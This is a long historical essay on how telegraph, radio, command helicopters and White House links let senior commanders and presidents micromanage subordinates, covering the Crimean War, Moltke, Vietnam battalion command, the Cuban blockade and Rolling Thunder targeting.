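# Military micromanagement through communications technology, from Vietnam to drone feeds and AI collectives

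## Command, delegation and the first electric links

Military micromanagement occurs when a senior commander directs details that the army has assigned to a junior one. A general who tells a platoon which street to search is micromanaging. For most of history distance kept the practice rare, because a general could not see what a lieutenant twenty miles away was doing or reach him in time to change it. The telegraph, radio, satellite links and live video gradually reduced those obstacles. Officers have complained about the result since at least the 1850s, and in *Tactical Generals*, Peter Singer (2009) gave that name to modern commanders who micromanage.

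Calling an intervention micromanagement does not imply that it did harm. Sometimes the senior knows something the junior does not, or a mistake by the junior could start a war. Over-centralization is harmful because it means making decisions at a higher level than the one best placed to make them. Whether a case of micromanagement was also over-centralization depends on the facts and is often hard to determine.

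### Who decides what

An army groups small units into larger ones, and each level in the chain of command is called an echelon. The table below shows the U.S. Army's echelons because most of the well-documented cases of long-distance interference are American. Its ranks and sizes come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The last column is simplified, since the boundaries shift with the task.

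| Echelon | Leader | Rough size | Decisions that normally belong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | Sergeant | 4–12 | Who fires, who moves, where each soldier takes cover |
| Platoon | Lieutenant | 16–50 | Which squad goes first, and by what path |
| Company | Captain | 60–200 | How three or four platoons combine to take one hill or a few streets |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 400–1,000 | Which company attacks, when, and with what support |
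| Brigade | Colonel | 4,000–4,700 | Which battalion has the main task, who gets the artillery, when to commit the reserve |
| Division | Major general | 12,000–16,000 | Where each brigade fights over the coming days, and how to supply it |

The corps is the level above the division, and the lieutenant general who commands it makes larger decisions than a division commander does. According to the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*, a corps commander may, for example, move a battalion or a whole brigade from one division to another.

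Soldiers also sort decisions into three levels: tactical (fighting single engagements), operational (conducting campaigns) and strategic (setting a war's aims). The two scales roughly match. A sergeant's decisions are tactical and take effect in seconds or minutes, while a corps commander ought to be thinking about next week. A major general who radios a sergeant directly spends his time on a problem of the next five minutes. He also bypasses four officers, each of whom had a plan that included that squad and may not know that the plan has changed.

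### One order, written twice

Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to choose how. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the doctrine manual on the subject, makes it the service's general approach. Detailed command is the customary name for the opposite: telling subordinates how to act, step by step, and requiring approval for changes. The difference is easiest to see in a single order. Suppose a lieutenant colonel wants one of his companies to capture a bridge. As a mission order, this invented example might read:

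> The battalion crosses the river at Millbrook tomorrow morning. Company B will take the stone bridge by 05:30 so that our trucks can use it. My intent is to have the trucks on the far bank before the enemy's reserve arrives, which I expect at about 08:00. By then I want a crossing that can carry trucks, and no enemy in a position to fire on it.

The same task under detailed command:

> Company B leaves the quarry at 04:00 by the east track, 1st Platoon leading. 1st Platoon halts at the mill at 04:45 and places its machine guns behind the churchyard wall. The guns open fire at 05:10. 2nd Platoon crosses the bridge at 05:15, and 3rd Platoon follows at 05:20. Report when you reach each point. Do not change the route or timing without my approval.

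Suppose the captain reaches the mill and finds that the enemy has blown up the bridge, but that trucks can cross at a ford 600 metres upstream. Under the first order, he uses the ford and informs the battalion. The second order gives no purpose, so he may not know that trucks matter. He has to stop, call the lieutenant colonel, describe ground that the colonel cannot see, and wait for a decision. If the radio fails, the company is still waiting at the bridge at sunrise.

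The first version works because of the part that begins "My intent". A commander's intent is a short statement of purpose and desired result that lets subordinates act when the plan fails. The U.S. Army wants it to be no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two echelons down to remember. Field Marshal Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that he never wrote a whole operation order himself but always drafted the intention.

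The second version is sometimes useful, though. If the artillery is going to shell the upstream bank at 05:10 to protect another battalion, a captain who sensibly improvises would lead his company into its own side's shells. For such reasons, U.S. Army doctrine treats mission command as a default but leaves commanders a good deal of room to depart from it. It allows tighter control where many units must act together in a short time, such as in air assaults, breaches of fortified lines and river crossings. An air assault may need exact timing for the flight and landing, but much less once the troops are on the ground. The Army also tells commanders to weigh the unit's training, the trust between ranks, the level of risk, the rules of engagement and how unclear the legal and ethical position is.

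In practice, commanders depart further from mission command. General Stephen Townsend, who headed the Army's training and doctrine command, conceded in the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere" because their superiors did not practice what they preached.

### Why armies delegate

Armies began to delegate out of necessity. As long as archers or musketeers fought in packed masses and the general could see most of the field, unquestioning obedience worked well enough, and independent thinking could wreck the plan. Kirkland (1990) explains in *Combat Leadership Styles* that rifles and explosive shells then forced soldiers to spread out, and armies extended beyond what a commander could see. According to HistoryNet, one of the last exceptions was Gettysburg in 1863, where George Meade's Union lines ran just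 over three miles and he could still watch most of the battle from a hill.

If a rider takes an hour to reach a distant wing, the situation his order addresses may no longer exist when he arrives. The American field regulations of 1905, which the U.S. Army still quotes, therefore directed commanders to state the objective and leave the means open when an order would take long to arrive and conditions might change on the way. The same rule applied whenever the sender could not completely foresee the circumstances, which is the case in most of war, even when messages travel quickly.

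Distant commanders also lack local knowledge, which is what the person on the spot knows and cannot fully or quickly pass upward. The captain at the mill can see how soft the riverbank is and how tired his men are. Given time, he could report all of it, but he would have to know beforehand which details the colonel needed. After Napoleon crushed their army at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers concluded that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and they built a command method on that conclusion. The method, later called *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), entered German regulations in 1888 and is the ancestor of American mission command. By Kirkland's account, however, German practice went through several false starts and moved firmly toward reliance on junior leaders only in 1916–18.

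The last reason to delegate is that a commander's attention is limited. Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the Prussian general staff from 1857, thought the benefit of constant personal intervention was "largely illusory". In the passage that the U.S. Army reprints, he argued that a commander who keeps intervening takes over his subordinates' work, which ruins their effectiveness and leaves him with more tasks than he can finish.

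Kirkland, a retired artillery officer turned historian, compared the two sides in three campaigns to see how much delegation helps an army win. At Sedan in May 1940 the French general Charles Huntziger had eleven divisions and more than 500 guns, while the German corps attacking across the Meuse had three and a third divisions and 120 guns, with dive bombers in support. Most of the German crossings failed, but the squads and platoons that got across attacked the French bunkers from behind on their own initiative. Huntziger denied neighbouring divisions the authority to strike the flanks of the breakthrough, and he ordered his mechanized reserve both to hold and to counterattack, so it did neither properly. In Malaya three Japanese divisions covered 500 miles in 54 days against a larger and better-equipped British force, partly by trusting sergeants with independent missions behind the lines.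 In Korea in 1950 the Chinese routed an American-led army that had tanks, trucks and control of the air. Chinese commanders briefed their junior leaders on the whole plan because they had little but bugles, whistles and flares to signal with once an attack began.

The side that trusted its juniors won each of the campaigns Kirkland compares. But he chose the campaigns, calls his treatment selective, and expressly declines to argue that command style decided them. Huntziger would probably have been a bad general under any system. The comparison does show that an army can fight coherently with hardly any communication during the battle, if its juniors understand the plan beforehand.

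A fast link weakens some of these reasons for delegating but not others. It nearly eliminates delay and makes distance matter much less. It carries only some local knowledge upward. It also gives the general more to attend to without increasing his capacity for attention.

### The Crimean cable

The Crimean War (1853–56), in which Britain and France fought Russia, gave governments their first chance to try this on a distant army. In the autumn of 1854 London waited twenty days for a full newspaper account of the battle of Balaclava. The press was furious, and Lord Aberdeen's government was failing. The Foreign Office proposed a relay of steamers, couriers and existing telegraph offices that would have cut the delay to five or six days. In December the cable-maker R. S. Newall offered to lay a telegraph line under the Black Sea from Varna, in what is now Bulgaria, to Balaclava, and the War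 Department accepted within a week. Peterson's *The Queen's Messenger* reconstructs the venture from archives. A storm wrecked Newall's first ship before it got clear of England. A second ship, the *Argus*, reached Varna at the end of March 1855 and laid the 400 miles of cable, most of it bare insulated wire thinner than a pencil.

The letters that Peterson quotes suggest that the war minister wanted the cable for quicker communication with Lord Raglan, the British commander, and quicker intelligence from the armies, at a time when newspapers were telling the public more than the cabinet knew. Popular accounts skip this motive and go straight to interference. Singer writes that generals "sipping tea back in England" quickly worked out that they could send daily plans to the front, and did, but he gives no source. Peterson does argue that the cable brought domestic politics into battlefield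 decisions. Raglan had already been unenthusiastic about the Foreign Office's relay scheme. Peterson reasonably guesses that he disliked losing the independence field commanders had enjoyed for centuries, though Raglan gave no particular reason.

General Pélissier, who commanded the French army in the Crimea, had to put up with military advice by telegraph from the emperor Napoleon III, according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*, which cites no document for this either. The same article quotes a diplomat, Sir Horace Rumbold, who deplored the "telegraphic demoralisation" of men who had once acted for themselves and were now content to sit at the end of a wire. A link lets superiors interfere, but it also lets subordinates ask permission, which is sometimes more comfortable than deciding for themselves.

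### The wire at the general's back, and Hitler's orders

Writers on command often repeat that Prussian generals hated having a telegraph wire at their backs. Defense One's *The Army Wants to Let Troops off the 'Digital Leash'* (2017) reports that they complained about constant telegrams from higher headquarters, but gives no name or date. The history site Weapons and Warfare attributes the complaint to an unnamed Austrian general in 1859, who says that nothing is worse than "campaigning with a wire in your back". Moltke wrote a history of that war, between Austria and the French and Piedmontese, which appears in *Moltkes militärische Werke* (1904). The line seems likely to come from that history, which would explain both versions, since a Prussian would have been describing another army's troubles. No passage has been confirmed, so the story remains a tradition.

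Moltke used the telegraph himself, although he thought the benefits of constant intervention were illusory. Weapons and Warfare describes him coordinating the opening moves of the wars of 1864 and 1866 from his office in Berlin. He used the wire to bring armies to the right place at the right time and left the tactics to the officers there.

Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of the general staff, imagined the supreme commander as a modern Alexander who would sit in a comfortable chair with a map and encourage his army commanders by telephone. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* reports that in 1914 the German First Army had no wire to its own corps until after the battle of Mons, and the Second Army had none until after St Quentin. The cavalry's radios had a very short range, and its commanders disliked them. By then, electric links could connect a capital to a headquarters, but they did not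 reliably reach the units doing the fighting.

Radio closed much of that gap by the Second World War, and Adolf Hitler is the standard example of what followed. In one sentence of an essay about drones, again without a source, Singer calls him notorious for sending highly detailed orders to individual units on the Eastern Front and bypassing the army's command staff. Hitler's own order of 21 January 1945 is stronger evidence. It made commanders down to the level of division personally responsible for reporting planned attacks and withdrawals early enough for him to countermand them. The order proves that he claimed a veto over the movements of divisions, but claims that he habitually directed battalions and companies need separate evidence.

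The German case suggests that doctrine alone does not prevent micromanagement. The German army practised *Auftragstaktik*, and its junior leaders had broken the French line at Sedan less than five years earlier. Its training and traditions still did not stop a head of state who wanted to make decisions himself and could transmit them in time.

It is also hard to blame the equipment alone. Moltke is a counterexample to Defense One's assertion that every improvement in information technology has led to more centralized and direct control, and Huntziger stifled his subordinates' initiative without any notable advance in communications. *Crossing the Line of Departure* (McGrath, 2006), a U.S. Army history of command in mobile warfare, separates the technology of command, from the horse to the satellite link, from its technique, meaning how a commander or an army organizes itself to lead with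 the technology it has. Moltke and Napoleon III had much the same technology, so the questions for each later case are who used the link once it made intervention possible, why they did, and with what result.

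## Helicopter command in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the senior officer with the new radio link was usually a lieutenant colonel commanding an American infantry battalion from a helicopter. His companies were spread across jungle and rice paddies, often out of sight of one another, and he spent much of the day flying above them with a bank of radios. He could speak to any of his captains within seconds, and to a lieutenant or sergeant if he chose. Soldiers who resented this called him the "squad leader in the sky".

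In 1962, when American forces in Vietnam officially only advised and supplied the South Vietnamese, Cyrus Vance, the Secretary of the Army, asked General Edward Rowny how helicopters might help there. In *Edward L. Rowny*, a volume of his recollections, Rowny says he suggested flying commanders around the battlefield to meet subordinates face to face, explain orders and see how they were doing. Many company commanders later complained, however, that their superiors stayed in the air.

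### The flying command post

The first users of command helicopters in Vietnam were South Vietnamese commanders and their American advisers. Viet Cong guerrillas would attack a small post and disappear, so the commander had to get there quickly and brief the relief force on the way, using several radios at once in a very noisy cabin. According to Weapons and Warfare, crews first managed this by lashing three FM radios together in the passenger compartment and fixing the aerials to the landing skids. In early 1963 the Army Concept Team in Vietnam, which Rowny led, drew up requirements for something better, and the first purpose-built consoles arrived that December. They were so big that two door gunners lost their seats, and the weight upset the helicopter's balance. But once the testers removed the map table and moved one of the radios, the console worked so well that in July 1964 the American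 headquarters in Saigon urgently requested a flying command post for every South Vietnamese division. The Joint Research and Test Activity, a military office that evaluated an airmobile company in Vietnam, also reported a need for one.

In 1965 the Army approved a basic console with five radios: two FM sets, a UHF set, a VHF set and a high-frequency set for long distances. Lieutenant General John Hay (1974), in *Tactical and Materiel Innovations*, describes how a command group, such as a South Vietnamese commander flying with American advisers, could use several radios at once.

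| Radio | Who was at the other end |
|---|---|
| First FM set | The commander's own ground units |
| Second FM set | American advisers with those units |
| UHF set | Forward air controllers, who directed the air strikes |
| High-frequency set | The corps network for air support |
| The helicopter's built-in radios | The other helicopters in the operation |

In an American unit, the passengers were normally the commander of the operation, his operations officer, and two liaison officers, one for artillery and one for aircraft. The commander of the helicopter unit, or his operations officer, usually flew as pilot or copilot. Hay adds that the commander of the next higher unit, or one of his staff, sometimes came along.

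Soldiers call a group of radios tuned to one frequency a net. A battalion commander shared one net with his captains, and each captain shared another with his lieutenants. The radios' FM signals traveled in roughly straight lines, so hills and thick vegetation reduced their range on the ground. Height solves most of that problem because the horizon is about 3 miles away for a man standing on a plain, but about 47 miles away for a man in a helicopter at 1,500 feet.

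The choice of radio made it even easier to reach far down the chain of command. The 11th Air Assault Division, an experimental unit that became the 1st Cavalry Division, chose the radios that ground troops used over aircraft radios because they had a longer range and almost any supply point could replace a broken one. As a result, a commander overhead could switch from the battalion's frequency to a company's and give orders directly to a platoon leader, while the company's captain listened on the same net.

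Many commanders never micromanaged from the air. Corcoran (1989), in *Maneuver Company Commanders and Their Battalion Commanders in Vietnam*, recalls a fight in October 1969, when he was a lieutenant leading a reconnaissance platoon. His platoon flew in by helicopter to help a rifle company that had run into North Vietnamese troops in bunkers. The North Vietnamese left only after several hours of fighting and a long bombardment by artillery and aircraft. Two of Corcoran's men died and six others were wounded. His battalion commander, whom he calls Colonel Max, circled overhead, took reports by radio and coordinated the supporting fire, while Corcoran ran the fight on the ground. After the fight, Max landed and flew out a badly wounded soldier rather than wait for a medical helicopter.

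### The case for a commander overhead

On that day Max was doing a battalion commander's job, which includes deciding what support a company gets. He would have had to make that decision wherever he was, and the helicopter gave him a better place to make it.

Hay, who commanded the 1st Infantry Division in 1967–68, argues that commanders in Vietnam had no good alternative to directing battles from a helicopter. The war had no front line. Helicopters had at least tripled the area that an infantry unit could control, and a commander at a traditional command post could not effectively direct units scattered through jungle. If he walked with one company, he would lose sight of the others and might lose radio contact with them. From the air he could watch the whole area, send a reserve by helicopter to block an escape route, or change the plan while the troops were still flying.

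Commanders' other reason for flying above the battle was to coordinate supporting fire. At Dak To, in the highlands near the Laotian and Cambodian borders, American and South Vietnamese forces fought four North Vietnamese regiments for about three weeks in November 1967. Hay reports that eighteen artillery batteries fired more than 170,000 rounds, while the Air Force flew 2,100 tactical sorties and 300 by B-52 bombers. Someone had to keep the shells away from the aircraft, and both shells and air strikes away from the infantry. This was difficult because, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *AN/MRC-108 Communications System*, air and ground forces used different radios, and in 1965 the Air Force had to develop a jeep-mounted set to connect them. The command helicopter carried both kinds, with an artillery officer and an air officer sitting next to the commander. Not all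 coordination had to go through him, since new transistor radios also let infantry, armour and artillery talk to each other directly, according to Weapons and Warfare.

Aircraft were valuable as relays even when no commander gave orders from them. In the first three months of 1966, American brigades used airborne relays in eighteen of the forty-two operations they reported. One type of aircraft could relay six conversations at once, including those of the battalion and brigade commanders, the artillery and the medical helicopters. Hay reports Lieutenant Colonel Tom Nicholson, who had commanded a signal battalion, as saying that medical evacuation and supply in the 1st Cavalry Division would have suffered severely without airborne relays.

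Good communications also gave the Americans an advantage over their enemy. Brigadier General William Van Harlingen, who commanded the 1st Signal Brigade, thought that the other side had to stick to prepared plans because it had few radios, while American commanders could adjust theirs as a battle developed. The North Vietnamese and Viet Cong compensated much as the Chinese had in Korea. They planned attacks in minute detail and often rehearsed them. If an orderly withdrawal became impossible, small-unit leaders had their men scatter and regroup at a prearranged place.

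Another argument for close supervision is that many junior officers were inexperienced. The Army had drafted Corcoran out of graduate school two years before he came under Max's command, and he took over a rifle company ten days after Max left. An experienced lieutenant colonel on the radio could help such an officer. Corcoran thought so at the time. He writes of Max that he "admired him enormously", and the other company commanders also rated Max far above his successor.

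His testimony is more persuasive than the generals', because Hay wrote from a division commander's viewpoint and Van Harlingen was praising his own branch's work. But it supports a fairly specific kind of command, in which the commander stayed in touch, brought in fire and let the lieutenant fight. It does not show that lieutenants wanted tactical instructions from the air.

Hay also lists practical drawbacks of the command helicopter. Bad weather forced it to fly low, where the enemy could hit it and it crowded the landing zone. Its heavy radios reduced the fuel it could carry. A single crash could kill the commander and all his key staff.

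### The squad leader in the sky

The view from a helicopter also seemed more complete than it was. A commander could see the landing zones and where shells were bursting, but leaves hid most of the riflemen and nearly all of the enemy. Live video later gave generals a view that was selective in a different way. In both cases the men on the ground still had much of the local knowledge, and senior officers had to ask them for it.

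Only one person at a time can talk on this kind of voice net, so when a colonel comes on to ask for a report or offer advice, nobody else can talk, and the captain has to stop listening to his platoons and answer. One of the former company commanders whose interviews Corcoran studied described his frustration when a senior officer broke into his limited radio communications in the middle of a firefight. "We saw such things as squad leaders in helicopters above us," he said, and he took it as a sign that his superiors did not trust him.

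In the clearest case of micromanagement in those interviews, a battalion commander tried to run a squad's ambush by radio from his operations centre, not from a helicopter. He ordered the sergeant in charge to hold his fire until he got the word. Choosing when to open fire in an ambush depends on seeing the enemy walk into it, which the commander could not do. He had also bypassed the captain and the lieutenant to take over a decision that belonged to the sergeant. Unless he had some reason that the interview leaves out, such as friendly troops nearby, this was over-centralization too.

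The captain's radio operator, a junior enlisted man, heard what the battalion and brigade commanders told the captain and passed it on to the privates. Another interviewee thought that senior leaders lost a good deal of respect that way. He blamed their "1,500 foot mentality", by which he meant leading from the air instead of by example.

The best-known version of the complaint involves several commanders at once. StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2016) describes a battalion commander on the ground with his brigade, division and corps commanders circling above him, each offering advice or giving orders, at a time when even the White House could telephone him in the bush. *Command in War* (1987, first published 1985), by the Israeli historian Martin van Creveld, puts a company commander in the same position. In his version the battalion commander circles lowest, with each higher rank above the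 one before, and all of them want the men on the ground to tune to their frequency and explain the situation.

Parts of this picture are easy to confirm. Both of Corcoran's battalion commanders flew over their companies every day. Air & Space's *If you remember Vietnam, you remember the Bell UH-1* quotes the memoir of Robert Mason, a helicopter pilot who wrote that he would gladly have spent an assault flying the brigade commander "up there at 5,000 feet", well out of danger. Hay's remark about higher commanders joining the command group means commanders from two echelons could be above one operation in the same aircraft.

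It is less certain that a full stack of commanders ever circled over a single company. Neither StrategyPage nor van Creveld ties the scene to a named battle, and the heights of 1,500 and 5,000 feet come from two different men, so they do not prove that commanders flew at both over the same company. It very probably happened, because so many commanders flew in helicopters and a big fight would attract them all. But it is unknown how often it happened, or how often the men at the top gave orders instead of just watching, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the normal way Americans fought in Vietnam.

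### Corcoran's interviews

Corcoran's study comes closest to a count of company commanders' opinions of their superiors. By 1989 he was a lieutenant colonel at the Army War College, which trains officers for senior posts. He used nearly 300 interviews with majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels who had fought in Vietnam and were then students there or at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Seventy-two of them had commanded companies in infantry, armoured or cavalry battalions. Corcoran reports that sixty percent condemned their battalion commanders for failures of leadership.

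According to his notes, he set aside seven of the 72 transcripts, six because the officer had not discussed senior leadership and one because nobody could transcribe the tape. Of the remaining 65 officers, 39 were negative about their battalion commanders and 26 were supportive. Even for a random sample, which this was not, the margin of error would be about twelve percentage points either way.

The officers interviewed were not a random sample, since all of them had stayed in the Army for another ten to eighteen years and done well in it. Corcoran suggests that the thousands who left might have had similar stories, and finds it remarkable that successful officers were so harsh about former bosses, some of whom were still serving. It is hard to know how this selection affected the results. Officers with bad commanders may have been more likely to quit, which would make 60 percent too low.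 But interviewers recorded these judgments long after the war was lost, when the Army had become very critical of its conduct in Vietnam. By then, most of the men had reached at least their old battalion commanders' rank, so they knew more about the job than they had during the war.

The 60 percent covers every sort of failing. One officer said that his battalion commander told him to report more enemy dead than his company had killed. Others complained of colonels who collected medals they had not earned, or who arrived in starched uniforms and scolded tired men for looking scruffy. Some thought their commanders were incompetent. Corcoran does not say how many of the 39 mentioned interference by radio, so his figure does not show what share of battalion commanders micromanaged.

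Many of the officers he quotes wanted to see more of their superiors. One dismissed his battalion commander as a man who dropped in by helicopter "when it was very, very safe". Another wished that the commanders who flew over and berated his company about security would "come down and visit with us and march for a while". That officer was objecting to both interference and absence, and the two complaints are consistent. A colonel who landed and walked with a company for a day would learn how tired the men were and how good the captain was, so he would have less to ask by radio and more reason to trust the answers.

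Corcoran also changed his mind for reasons unrelated to interference. In April 1970, four months after giving up the battalion, Max flew in and asked him to sign a recommendation for a Silver Star for the October fight. Corcoran remembered Max doing little that day beyond circling, coordinating fire and landing in a secure clearing, yet the recommendation read as though Max had won the battle single-handed. Corcoran signed it, but afterwards he began to compare Max with his successor, whom Corcoran had despised, and realized that they had done the same things. Both flew by day and slept at the fire base, and neither ever spent a night in the field or joined a ground operation with his unit.

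The Army's system for assigning commanders probably also made micromanagement worse. Officers usually commanded a battalion for only six months, so that more of them could gain combat experience. One company commander served under four battalion commanders in a year. A newly arrived colonel did not know which of his captains he could rely on, and by the time he did, he was about to leave. Several interviewees also said that their commanders had not worked with troops for many years. Such colonels had good reason to feel unsure of their units, and they could easily check on them by radio.

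### Van Creveld on the demand for information

Van Creveld treats the stacked helicopters as one symptom of an American command system that required more information than it could handle. Headquarters at every level in Vietnam wanted detailed reports, and supplying them burdened the networks and staffs so much that important messages moved slowly. More equipment and staff were added to fix the delays, but these produced more reports. A commander's requests for information could therefore harm a company even if he gave it no orders.

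The nature of the war encouraged this. In earlier wars, a headquarters could follow a battle by watching the front line move on a map. Hay describes the daily map in Vietnam as a sprinkling of red and blue symbols over the whole area, with no front line. Headquarters could not measure progress in miles, so they relied on counts, above all of enemy dead.

The communications network was much larger in Vietnam than in earlier wars. A corps had four channels to a division in the Second World War, and eight was standard in Korea. In Vietnam, thirty-two channels to a single brigade, one echelon below a division, were common. The operations centre of Hay's old division had thirty-five direct lines. According to VHPA, an association of helicopter pilots who served in Vietnam, the 1st Signal Brigade grew to almost 23,000 people, about as many as a division.

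These figures measure capacity, and a large network is not necessarily overloaded. Hay saw the growth purely as a gain, with "a proportionate effect on the commander's ability to influence the battle". But Bergen's *Military Communications*, the Army's own history of signals in the war, is closer to van Creveld's view. It describes communications systems struggling to keep up with an "information explosion" and finds that better communications do not necessarily improve command. Hay and Bergen could both be right, since a commander with more influence over a battle can also do more harm.

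Some of the information was also false. The officer whose battalion commander had asked for a higher body count said he inflated his numbers for two or three weeks, until he was wounded: "If we had 3, I'd say 5." He suspected that others were doing the same and that this exaggerated the whole picture. More channels would only have delivered such numbers faster. A colonel who depended on radio reports had little chance of catching the lie.

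The North Vietnamese and Viet Cong were also intercepting American radio traffic and using it. According to HistoryNet, when intelligence officers proved this to General Creighton Abrams, the American commander in Vietnam, in early 1970, he replied, "They are reading our mail, and it has to stop!" Command helicopters were only one source of that traffic, and one of the later consoles included a device for secure speech. Still, every unnecessary question over an open net gave the enemy more to intercept.

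An organization that lacks the information for a task can try to gather and process more of it, or it can divide the task so that each part needs less. Van Creveld recommends the second approach, which does not depend on better radios and which he thinks has generally served armies better. A battalion commander who leaves the ground fight to his captains needs to know roughly where they are, what they are facing and what support they want, and they can tell him in a few short radio calls. To time a squad's ambush, he would need to know what the sergeant can see at that moment, and the enemy may have walked past by the time the sergeant has described it.

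## White House orders in Cuba and Vietnam

During the same years, presidents began giving orders about individual ships and aircraft from Washington, without the view of the fighting that a battalion commander had from his helicopter. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so he may lawfully give orders to anyone in uniform, from an admiral to a private. Soldiers objected that he usually lacked the training and local knowledge to do it well.

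In *The Political-Military Rivalry for Operational Control in U.S. Military Actions*, Lloyd Matthews (1998) tested that objection against the main cases. Matthews, a retired Army colonel who had served in Vietnam, sympathised with the soldiers, but he checked many of their favourite stories and was surprised at how often he found little basis for them. He also notes that the officers who complained about the White House in 1975 belonged to the generation that had stacked command helicopters over small fights.

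### The Cuban blockade

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy ordered the Navy to stop ships carrying more weapons to the island. General David Burchinal of the Air Force later said scornfully that the civilians at the Pentagon had a telephone line "right to the deck of the damn destroyer" enforcing the blockade. By his account, the first ship to arrive ignored the order to stop. The civilians looked at one another, and Kennedy, who was giving the orders himself, told the destroyer to let it go.

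The telephone line to the destroyer may be an embellishment. During an evacuation from Beirut fourteen years later, the officer in charge of communications at the Pentagon's command centre could get a secure voice link only as far as the fleet's flagship. Matthews still accepts that Kennedy controlled the blockade in detail, but criticises Burchinal for ignoring Kennedy's reason for doing so.

On 21 October Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy, had explained to Kennedy and his advisers how the blockade would work. A warship would order an approaching vessel to stop for inspection. If the vessel kept going, the warship would fire across its bow and, if that failed, into its rudder, to disable it without sinking it. The Navy wanted every captain to follow the same procedure because it had about 180 ships to direct and a million square miles of sea to cover.

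Kennedy approved the plan but did not feel bound by it. The third step of the naval procedure was a shot into a Soviet ship's rudder, which might start a nuclear war. Kennedy wanted to be free to let a ship through, wait for one with a particular cargo, delay the start, or move the blockade line closer to Cuba, which would give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, more time to signal his captains. These options conflicted with a procedure that every captain was supposed to carry out in the same way.

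Matthews thinks that mission command, under which Kennedy would have told the Navy his aim and let it improvise, failed because the civilians did not trust Anderson to understand the aim. On the evening of 24 October, the day the blockade took effect, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, asked Anderson exactly what the Navy would do at the first interception. Anderson answered that he had already covered this. McNamara lectured him on the danger of humiliating Khrushchev and asked again. Anderson waved the Navy's regulations at him and shouted, "It's all in there!" McNamara replied that he didn't give a damn what John Paul Jones, the Navy's hero of the American Revolution, would have done. The meeting ended with Anderson suggesting that McNamara go back to his office and let the Navy run the blockade.

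That version comes from Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision*, and Matthews warns that the witnesses disagreed. Anderson himself could not remember putting it that way about the regulations. McNamara certainly lost confidence in him, and Anderson was out of his post within a year. A statement of intent is useful only if the subordinate accepts it as a guide to his own decisions, and Anderson gave McNamara no sign that he did. Kennedy had a wider view of the risks than his subordinates, which therefore gave him the kind of reason to intervene that Christopher Lamb requires in his general defence of civilian oversight, published by INSS, a Pentagon research institute.

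The risks were even greater than Kennedy thought. The Soviets had 162 nuclear warheads in Cuba when the CIA was reporting none, and two days after the blockade began they moved warheads closer to the missiles and aircraft that would carry them. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he was withdrawing the missiles, and Matthews concludes that events vindicated Kennedy. The outcome supports Kennedy's caution more clearly than his decision to direct the ships from Washington, since an admiral who shared his fears might have handled them just as carefully, and Khrushchev might have backed down in either case. In *Presidential Control of Force*, George (1967) takes a fair view of the general question, calling the French premier Georges Clemenceau's remark that war is too important to leave to generals a "dangerous half-truth" and saying the same of Charles de Gaulle's reply that politics is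 too serious to leave to politicians.

Even a justified intervention can hinder the people who have to carry it out. During the Berlin crisis of August 1961, Kennedy sent a battle group by road to West Berlin and had an aide connect the White House by telephone to the moving convoy. During the crisis, General Clyde Eddleman, who commanded the U.S. Army in Europe, tried to call his own subordinate in Berlin. The operator told him that Kennedy was on the line and that McNamara, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the supreme allied commander in Europe were waiting, in that order. Orwin Talbott, who worked for the chairman at the time, told this story 35 years later and may have made it neater than it was. But company commanders in Vietnam had the same problem on their radio nets.

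### Choosing targets in North Vietnam

President Lyndon Johnson controlled the bombing of North Vietnam at a much slower pace. The campaign, called Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 until autumn 1968. Commanders in the Pacific proposed targets to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who sent their recommendations to McNamara. After civilian officials in the Pentagon and the State Department reviewed the recommendations, Johnson, McNamara and a few other advisers chose the targets, usually over lunch on Tuesdays. The Joint Chiefs sent the approved list to the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, which passed it to the Air Force and Navy units that flew the missions.

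Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, whom Matthews quotes, add that Johnson and McNamara discouraged comprehensive campaign plans and refused to consider more than a week's targets at a time. No officer regularly attended the Tuesday lunches until late 1967, more than two years after American ground troops arrived.

Suppose that on a Wednesday, a field commander's reconnaissance photographs showed workers preparing positions for anti-aircraft guns beside a bridge. If that week's list of approved targets included the bridge but not the gun positions, he could bomb the bridge but would have to ask for permission to attack the positions. He might not get an answer until the following Tuesday, and by then the guns could already be firing at his pilots.

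Johnson controlled the bombing through a rule that nobody could bomb a target until he had approved it. He needed no live link to do this. A courier on a weekly flight to Honolulu could have carried the list of targets, and a president could have imposed the same rule with the communications of 1865. Micromanaging by withholding permission is slower than micromanaging by radio, but it can extend just as far down the chain of command.

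Johnson reportedly boasted that the Air Force could not bomb "the smallest outhouse north of the 17th parallel", the border between North and South Vietnam, without asking him. The boast is good evidence of his attitude, but some other stories about him are much less reliable. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, wrote that after North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, in January 1968, Johnson radioed orders to the tail gunner of a bomber. Schwarzkopf could not remember his source when Matthews asked for it. A communications officer who had been at the headquarters in Japan through which such a call would probably have passed told Matthews that he had never heard of it and did not believe it happened. Johnson did follow the fighting at Khe Sanh closely, keeping a scale model of the besieged base in the White House and receiving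 daily reports, but this is not evidence that he commanded the battle.

The Joint Chiefs objected most strongly to the pace of the bombing. Johnson wanted to increase it gradually and pause it from time to time, hoping that North Vietnam would negotiate. The Chiefs argued that a gradual campaign would give the North Vietnamese time to repair damage and build up their air defences.

Johnson imposed the limits because he feared that China or the Soviet Union would enter the war. China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American troops approached its border, and he did not want that to happen again. A stray bomb on Chinese territory or on a Soviet freighter in Haiphong harbour could have had consequences that no wing commander was in a position to judge, so it was the president's job to decide how much of that risk to take.

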